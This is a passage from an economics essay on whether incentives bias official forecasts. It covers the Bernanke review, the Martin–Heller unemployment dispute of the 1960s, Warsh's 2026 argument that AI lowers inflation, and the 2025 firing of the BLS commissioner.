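Later European experience suggests that optimism can shift to longer-term forecasts. Larch, Malzubris and Busse report in *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes* that some EU governments used optimism about medium-term growth to postpone cutting deficits. In 2011 the EU invited its members to strengthen medium-term planning, but its supervision still concentrates on the year ahead. An independent forecast for next year's budget does little to restrain a ministry's assumptions about productivity five years ahead.

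Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility overestimated productivity for years, though it had no fiscal plans of its own to defend. Independence probably reduces optimism where ministers had been causing it, but it doesn't give forecasters any more knowledge about the economy.

### The Bernanke review

After inflation surged in 2021 and 2022, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared the Bank with six other central banks and found its record since 2015 generally in the middle of the group. It also compared the Bank with outside forecasters of the British economy. The table gives root mean square errors for forecasts one year ahead, in percentage points.

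| | Bank, 2015–19 | Outsiders, 2015–19 | Bank, mid-2021 to 2023 | Outsiders, mid-2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.64 | 0.62 | 4.60 | 4.67 |
| Output growth | 0.85 | 0.84 | 3.75 | 3.90 |
| Unemployment | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 1.66 |

The Bank's inflation errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of outside forecasters, so both were wrong at the same times and by similar amounts. Bernanke attributes the large errors mainly to the pandemic, energy prices and disrupted supply chains. The Bank might have had a motive to predict that inflation would soon return to its target, but private forecasters had no target to defend. Because they made similar errors, institutional bias is unlikely to be the main cause, unless they were copying the Bank. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks,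 despite the large recent errors.

In February 2021 the Bank forecast higher unemployment than occurred because it could not assume policies that ministers had not yet announced. It therefore left out an extension of the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home. Most people expected the extension, and it came shortly afterwards.

Bernanke's harshest criticism was of the Bank's forecasting tools. Some of the software was out of date, the main economic model had significant shortcomings, and staff had to transfer some results between models by hand. This left them little time to study past errors or work out alternative scenarios.

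Bernanke also criticized what he called incrementalism. Staff started each forecast from the previous one, made small changes, and used personal judgment to correct models that no longer fitted the data. That usually works, but he warned that it could make staff slower to recognize structural changes. If AI began to alter the relationship between output and employment, for example, staff might adjust the unemployment forecast a little each quarter without asking whether the model was wrong.

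Bernanke recommended that Bank of England staff regularly explain large forecast errors to policymakers and that the Bank publish alternative scenarios with its main forecast. He also wanted more attention to productivity and to how well workers match the available jobs. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations.

### Errors that persist without bias

A sensible forecaster can be wrong in the same direction for years without wishful thinking or any motive to mislead. Suppose trend growth falls by one percentage point and stays there, and the forecaster follows the learning rule that fits American productivity forecasts. Leaving aside random variation, all ten forecasts in the first decade are too high, by an average of 0.6 points. That is more than the 0.4 points Frankel found for forecasts one year ahead.

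Over a long enough period, upward and downward shifts in the trend would tend to cancel out. Few studies of official forecasts cover more than one or two shifts, so a researcher who studies a period of slowing growth is likely to find optimism. In research that Frankel reviews, the White House budget office overestimated revenue from 1986 to 1993, then underestimated it from 1993 to 1999. Unexpectedly fast growth in the later 1990s could explain much of the change, although a new president also took office in 1993.

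Slow learning does not explain all of Frankel's findings. Under the same rule, the average error for the decade rises only from 0.6 points in forecasts one year ahead to 0.7 points three years ahead, whereas in his data it more than quadruples. The recession at the end of his sample could explain part of the difference. Slow learning also does not explain why deficit forecasts repeatedly fall just below a legal limit, or why IMF errors are related to votes at the UN.

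### What these tests imply for technology

Finance ministries' optimism about growth gives some reason to expect them to be optimistic about productivity, one of growth's two components. But a ministry can overstate growth in several ways, with different implications for workers. The table shows three, for an economy where output actually grows by 1.5 percent a year.

| | Productivity growth | Growth in hours | Output growth |
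|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Too optimistic about productivity | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Too optimistic about employment | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Too optimistic about productivity, too pessimistic about employment | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

All three forecasts overstate growth by half a point, so a study of growth forecasts would score them equally. The first is not misleading about total employment, the second is too optimistic about workers' prospects, and the third is too pessimistic. A minister who exaggerates AI's economic benefits may also exaggerate how many tasks it will take over.

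Even a correct forecast of total hours can hide displacement. The studies of growth, budgets and inflation therefore cannot show whether officials understate it.

Unemployment forecasts bear more directly on labor disruption, and they are not consistently optimistic. CBO's two-year unemployment forecasts have an average error of almost zero. In a 2000 study that Frankel cites, Frendreis and Tatalovich found that Democratic administrations tended to predict too much unemployment and Republican ones too much inflation. Each party apparently overestimated the problem it was traditionally more concerned about.

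A direct test would be whether information available at the time could have predicted errors about particular occupations. Atalay came close to this by comparing BLS's errors for 2010–19 with automation-risk scores. Although his result covers only one decade, it is better evidence of understated displacement than any number of overoptimistic budgets. BLS has no budget deficit to understate, so the finance ministries' motive for optimism cannot explain its error.

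## Cases that test whether incentives shape official forecasts

Statistical tests can show that forecasts lean in one direction, but they rarely show why. Individual episodes sometimes reveal the reason, because there is a record of what officials wanted, what they said in public and occasionally what their staff advised. Three American episodes concern technology and jobs: a dispute in the early 1960s about the causes of unemployment, the argument in 2026 over whether AI justifies lower interest rates, and the dismissal of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025.

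### What each explanation predicts

Someone who chooses the motive after seeing a forecast can make almost any forecast look self-serving. They can say that an official who predicts few job losses wants to calm the public, and that one who predicts many wants a bigger training budget. To avoid this, the table lists in advance what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
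| Reassurance: officials avoid alarming the public and investors | Public statements are calmer than private ones, especially when people are already nervous |
| Budget optimism: faster growth makes the accounts look better | Officials who write budgets forecast more growth than those who don't |
| Instrument: officials favor a diagnosis that their own tools can treat | Central bankers blame weak demand, and labor departments blame a lack of skills |
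| Political control: officials say what the government wants to hear | Forecasts change after a president applies pressure or replaces someone |
| Method: the rules of the calculation cause the error | The same error recurs under different governments for as long as the rules last |
| Honest uncertainty: nobody knows enough | Errors go in both directions, and outsiders with other motives make them too |

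Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if one of them made it more likely than the other did. For a central banker who may be sincere or may be pleasing the president,

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × P(action if sincere) / P(action if pleasing the president)

Raising interest rates against the president's wishes is much stronger evidence of an official's sincerity than making a forecast the president likes. Suppose the president wants lower rates, and an official is equally likely to be a sincere optimist about AI or a pliable one. Either would say that AI will bring inflation down, so the forecast leaves the odds even. If a sincere official would raise rates 60 percent of the time and a pliable one 20 percent, a rate increase moves the odds to three to one that the official is sincere.

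### Martin and Heller on unemployment, 1961 to 1964

In March 1961, with nearly 7 percent of the American labor force unemployed, President Kennedy's economic officials gave Congress conflicting explanations. William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified that unemployment was largely structural. According to Time's *The Economy* (1961), he blamed technological change and said the problem was concentrated among less skilled workers in farming, mining, transport and blue-collar manufacturing. He said these workers needed retraining, and that trying to employ them through "massive monetary and fiscal stimulation" would cause inflation. Some economists who shared his view feared that several million people had become what Time's *State of Business* called "unemployables", unable to find work even in good times.

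The CEA, under its chairman Walter Heller, told the same committee that the real cause was "inadequate demand". Its tables showed that unemployment had risen by similar amounts since 1957 in industries with very different technologies, as one would expect if customers everywhere were spending too little. Heller's diagnosis called for a tax cut, but if Martin was right, that would raise prices before it reached the unemployed. Martin's diagnosis called for training, which would prepare people for jobs that did not exist if Heller was right.

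Kennedy called both men to the White House, where they agreed that they differed only in emphasis. But a year later, at a senator's request, Martin sent Congress a staff memorandum that restated the structural case. Wernick (1962), in *Some Aspects of Structural Unemployment*, pointed out that manufacturers employed over 2 million fewer production workers than in 1953, a fall of one-sixth, while producing about one-fifth more. He admitted that nobody could say what had happened to those workers, because the statistics did not follow people from job to job. He also thought that employers might meet any further demand for labor mostly by hiring people from outside the labor force, which would leave persistent unemployment high.

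According to Killingsworth's *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (1979), Heller told senators in October 1963 that a large tax cut would by itself bring unemployment down to 4 percent. The cut was eventually worth $13 billion, about a hundred times what the government was then spending under its main training law.

Congress passed the tax cut early in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.4 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965 and 3.3 percent in early 1969. Most economists concluded that Heller had been right. Killingsworth, who had argued in the 1960s that unemployment was structural, replied that factors other than the tax cut explained about three-quarters of the fall.

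| Cause | Effect on the unemployment rate by 1969, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The Vietnam War took young men into the army or kept them in college | −0.9 |
| Government job programs grew, and officials began to count their participants as employed | −0.5 |
| BLS changed its definitions again in 1967 | −0.2 |
| **Total** | **−1.6** |
| Actual fall since early 1964 | −2.1 |

By this reckoning, unemployment would otherwise have been about 4.9 percent in 1969, well above Heller's target. But 1.3 points of the fall had happened by the end of 1965, when the large increase in the draft was only a few months old. Even if the job programs had already had their full effect by then, 0.8 points of that fall would remain. Killingsworth also notes that defense industries created about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968. This suggests that the tax cut was not the only cause, but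 military orders also add to demand.

Killingsworth's better evidence is that employment among less educated men fell between 1965 and 1969, while the economy was booming. Their unemployment rate also fell, so some of them had probably retired or given up looking for work. Strong demand had not restored the kind of work they used to do.

The outcome therefore supported Heller on the main question of the 1960s. Wernick's fear that newcomers would take most of the new jobs while unemployment stayed high proved wrong. Martin's warning about inflation was more accurate. Consumer prices rose by less than 2 percent in 1965 and by more than 5 percent in 1969, although by then the government was fighting a war and had been slow to raise taxes to pay for it.

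Heller's position suited the CEA, which advises the president on economic policy, because a shortage of demand was the strongest argument for the tax cut the council wanted. This fits the instrument hypothesis, but it also fits the reverse order of events, in which economists who already believed in managing demand took jobs with a president willing to try it.

Martin's position contradicts the hypothesis as the table states it. The Fed's main tool works on demand, so under the hypothesis its chairman should have blamed weak demand, but Martin said the Fed could do little. His position would fit a revised hypothesis that officials prefer a diagnosis that excuses them from using their tools, since he did not want to risk inflation. But a hypothesis that covers both claiming a problem and disowning it can't predict which officials will do.

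People with other interests also supported the structural explanation. Ewan Clague, the BLS commissioner, who had no policy tools, testified in December 1961 that structural change "is a factor which cannot be ignored", although the president's council was playing it down. The research director of the main trade union federation, the AFL-CIO, thought both explanations were right.

The council later reversed its position, although its role had not changed. In July 1978 its chairman said that the government had to reduce unemployment by addressing specific structural problems. The unemployment rate was 5.7 percent, almost the same as the 5.6 percent of October 1963. The reversal could have been a matter of convenience, because inflation was much higher in 1978 and made another round of stimulus less attractive, but it could also have been a response to fifteen years of disappointing evidence.

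Killingsworth argued that a "quasi-religious faith" in markets led the economists on Heller's council to accept weak evidence on one side and dismiss good evidence on the other. He did not accuse them of bad faith. He complained that they relied on a study of whether structural unemployment had surged after mid-1957 despite adequate demand, which he said no structuralist had ever claimed. His objection is slightly too strong, because Wernick had written that consumer demand was high in 1959 and the economy "excessively stimulated", which is close to the claim the study tested.

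### Whether AI justifies lower interest rates

In November 2025, shortly before President Trump chose him to lead the Fed, Kevin Warsh wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". His reasoning rests on the labor cost of each unit of output, which grows at roughly the rate of pay growth minus the rate of productivity growth. If pay rises by 4 percent a year and productivity by 1.5 percent, labor cost per unit rises by about 2.5 percent. If AI lifts productivity growth to 2.5 percent, labor cost per unit rises by only about 1.5 percent. Firms can then raise pay without raising prices as fast, so the Fed has less inflation to fight. The Stanford Review adds that Warsh wanted the Fed to cut rates before the productivity gains arrived.

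Greenspan had taken a similar gamble in 1996 by holding rates steady, and inflation did not rise. But faster productivity growth also encourages firms to borrow and invest, which raises the neutral rate, the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates spending nor restrains it. A rule of thumb that the economist John Taylor published in 1993 combines the two effects. If unemployment and output are where the Fed wants them,

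change in interest rate = change in neutral rate + 1.5 × change in inflation

Suppose AI raises the neutral rate by half a point. If it also lowers inflation by one point, the Fed should cut its rate by one point. If the rush to build data centers instead raises inflation by half a point, the Fed should raise its rate by 1.25 points. An honest economist could expect either outcome, depending mainly on how soon AI increases output.

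Most of the evidence in 2026 favored higher interest rates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fed chair Warsh, concerned about inflation, says bank 'has more work'* (2026) reports that the Fed's preferred measure of inflation was 3.7 percent in July, against a target of 2 percent, and that at least three members of its rate-setting committee were on record in favor of an increase. It also describes the president's "vocal insistence" that rates should fall. The war with Iran had pushed up oil prices, and AI was adding to inflation. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, explains that AI companies were using so much memory that prices of personal computers and related equipment had risen by 9.7 percent in a year, whereas computers were getting cheaper in the 1990s. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, said that AI's effect on prices was clear, but that its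 effect on productivity "remains unclear".

In September the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent, its first increase since 2023. Warsh then suggested that more increases could follow, and the Dow Jones share index fell by 631 points, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026). In October Warsh told an IMF conference that AI was "hitting the demand side of the economy before it's hitting the supply side", as ABC News reported. This resembled his critics' argument against early rate cuts. The Fed left rates unchanged later that month. By early December, prices excluding food and energy were rising by 3.3 percent a year, and investors and economists widely expected another rate increase, according to Inquisitr's *Trump says Kevin Warsh called to praise economy* (2026).

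The simplest form of political control, in which a president demands lower rates and gets them, failed in September. Such an inconvenient action should raise the odds of sincerity, but by less than in the earlier example, because Warsh has only one vote on a committee of 12. With inflation so far above target and several colleagues openly favoring an increase, even a pliable chairman might have gone along to avoid losing the vote.

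Political control can also work through appointments. A president who wants lower rates can choose an economist who already believes that technology will make lower rates safe. The Fed's public view of AI then moves toward the president's, even though the economist is sincere and nobody has pressured him. Warsh published his argument before his nomination, which is consistent with both long-held conviction and seeking the job.

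Warsh also has a reputation to protect because he made the forecast. Levin worried that Warsh might overreact to falling AI shares and abandon further rate increases. But Levin thought the October pause was right, so it is poor evidence that Warsh overreacted.

This case counts against the reassurance hypothesis. A chairman mainly concerned with keeping investors calm would not have talked about more rate increases in September. In November, Saphir and Schneider (2026) reported in *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution* that the American public was growing wary of AI. Three days later, Warsh spent longer on AI's dangers than in any previous speech and warned that the risks, if overlooked, could be "highly disruptive and economically costly", according to Rugaber.

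The November speech is harder to interpret as evidence about interest rates. Warsh said nothing about inflation, although many of his colleagues blamed data centers for making it worse. His silence could have been tact toward the president, but he also dislikes giving hints before meetings. *Kevin Warsh finally threw Wall Street some crumbs on what he's thinking* (Pringle, 2026) reported that he had said at Jackson Hole in August that the Fed's "predominant focus" should be on prices. The speech's gloomier tone doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who wanted lower rates could use optimism or pessimism about AI to argue for them. If AI succeeds and lowers inflation, the Fed can cut rates, and if AI disappoints investors and causes a slump, the Fed will have to cut them.

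Lisa Cook warned in February that rate cuts may not cure unemployment caused by AI, which was less convenient for anyone who wanted cuts. Like Martin, she was a central banker describing a problem that central banks can't fix. Both cases count against the idea that officials see only problems their own tools can solve, although Fed officials who expect AI unemployment would also be glad if the responsibility lay elsewhere.

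The Treasury has a more obvious financial interest. The government's gross debt is about $40 trillion, so an interest rate one percentage point lower on all of it would eventually save about $400 billion a year (somewhat less because the government owes part of the debt to itself). Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported Warsh's argument and that other economists were divided. The White House also forecasts much faster growth than CBO. Budget optimism would explain both Bessent's support and the White House forecast, but so would the administration's sincere belief in an AI boom. The two growth forecasts also rest on different assumptions about policy.

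### Renaming AI

The US government has certainly controlled the words its agencies use for AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their reports, websites and letters. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress.

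The order presents the name as a judgment about what the technology can do and refers to "the limitless opportunities" it creates. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. Even so, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports uneven compliance. A State Department page uses both terms, and six of 12 research projects announced by the Department of Energy have "AI" in their descriptions. The Fed and BLS have adopted the new term, even though the Fed sets interest rates independently of the president.

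This shows that the president can change within weeks what official economists call the technology, but not that he changed any forecast. BLS had released its latest projections a month before the order, so the next round is the first the order could affect. It is also much easier for an agency's staff to change a name than to change a number they would later have to defend.

A better test will be possible in a few years because the order covers only the executive branch. CBO works for Congress, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". If BLS and the Fed become steadily more optimistic about AI than CBO and state forecasters who use the same data, it will be reasonable to suspect political influence. Document searches for this comparison will need to include both names, because searching only for the old one would make federal interest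 in AI seem to collapse in October 2026.

The name "Super Intelligence" could mislead readers even if the numbers are sound. The BLS projection assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace. To most researchers, though, superintelligence means a machine that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. A student who reads that BLS has considered the effects of "Super Intelligence" on accountants may think the projection allows for such a machine.

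### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

On August 1, 2025, BLS reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said, without offering evidence, that the figures had been rigged. BLS routinely revises its estimates because some employers return the survey late, but these revisions were unusually large. Clague, who had publicly contradicted the emphasis of Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers in 1961, remained BLS commissioner until 1965.

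Trump objected to a measurement of past employment, and a different part of the agency produces the ten-year projections. But economists who saw their commissioner lose her job over an unwelcome number might hesitate to publish another. If political control shapes the projections, those BLS makes after August 2025 should show fewer losses from AI, or more growth in the technology jobs that the administration often talks about.

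BLS finished its 2023–33 projections a year before the dismissal. It released the 2024–34 round about four weeks after the dismissal, so most of the work must have been done beforehand, and the 2025–35 round a year later. In all three rounds, BLS projected that employment of customer service representatives and claims adjusters would grow about 8 to 9 percentage points less than total employment. It projected that employment of software developers would grow faster than total employment, by about 14 points in the first round, 13 in the second and only 6 or 7 in the third. The largest change was therefore a much less optimistic projection for an occupation at the center of the technology boom. In the latest round, BLS also named AI as a likely cause of the projected loss of office jobs.

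These figures show no sign of the predicted effect. They can't rule it out, since BLS might have projected even larger losses under the old commissioner, and three occupations are a small sample. Self-censorship would also be most likely to affect work that is never published, such as a second set of projections with much faster AI progress. BLS does not publish one, but Machovec and her BLS colleagues had already described its cautious rule for new technologies in early 2025, before the dismissal.

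Comparing each projection with what the published method and past data imply would be more useful than comparing it with actual employment in 2035. Actual employment won't help much because the average error for an occupation was more than 20 percent in the rounds that BLS reviewed up to 1995, so nobody could detect that an official had changed a projection by two points. If analysts' adjustments suddenly began to favor politically sensitive occupations, and their one-line explanations did not justify this, the pattern could be visible within a year.

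Interference with the employment statistics would do more lasting damage, because none of the forecasts in this history can be scored without reliable data on outcomes. There is no evidence that this has happened, and it would be difficult to hide for long, since states collect unemployment insurance records from nearly all employers and BLS uses them to correct its monthly survey every year.

### When officials believe what suits them

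Some officials have made alarming statements that brought their institutions no obvious benefit. For example, no interest rate decision depended on Haldane's 2018 warning about displacement. His 2015 figure of 15 million jobs is a weaker example, since the same speech argued against raising rates. Barr described a "jobless boom" although he thought the evidence favored a milder outcome. Speakers do get attention for such warnings. But Haldane, Barr and Martin are all exceptions to the idea that officials always reassure the public. The evidence for it is mainly Mnuchin and Bailey, who may simply have believed what they said.

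Incentives are also a poor explanation for why official projections leave out technological unemployment, and forecasting methods are a better one. CBO works for Congress and BLS for the executive branch, yet both assume that employment will return to normal in the long run. They made the same assumption under presidents of both parties and long before anyone had a reason to promote or defend AI.

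Still, a convenient method may stay in use because nobody important wants to replace it. Britain's OBR knows no more about the future of AI than BLS does, yet it has published a scenario in which technology permanently raises unemployment, so uncertainty didn't prevent BLS from publishing something similar. BLS staff may have thought such a projection too speculative to be useful, or they may have wanted to avoid the headlines. Their published explanations would probably be the same either way.

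Transcripts of the Fed's rate-setting meetings offer the best chance of learning whether Warsh believed his case about AI or made it because it served his interests. The Fed publishes them after about five years, so those from 2026 should appear in early 2032. If they show Warsh making the same case to colleagues who disagreed with him, as Greenspan did in the 1990s, that will be good evidence that he believed it. If they show doubts that he kept out of his speeches, the incentive explanations will look much stronger. The transcripts will be less useful for explaining why the president chose him.
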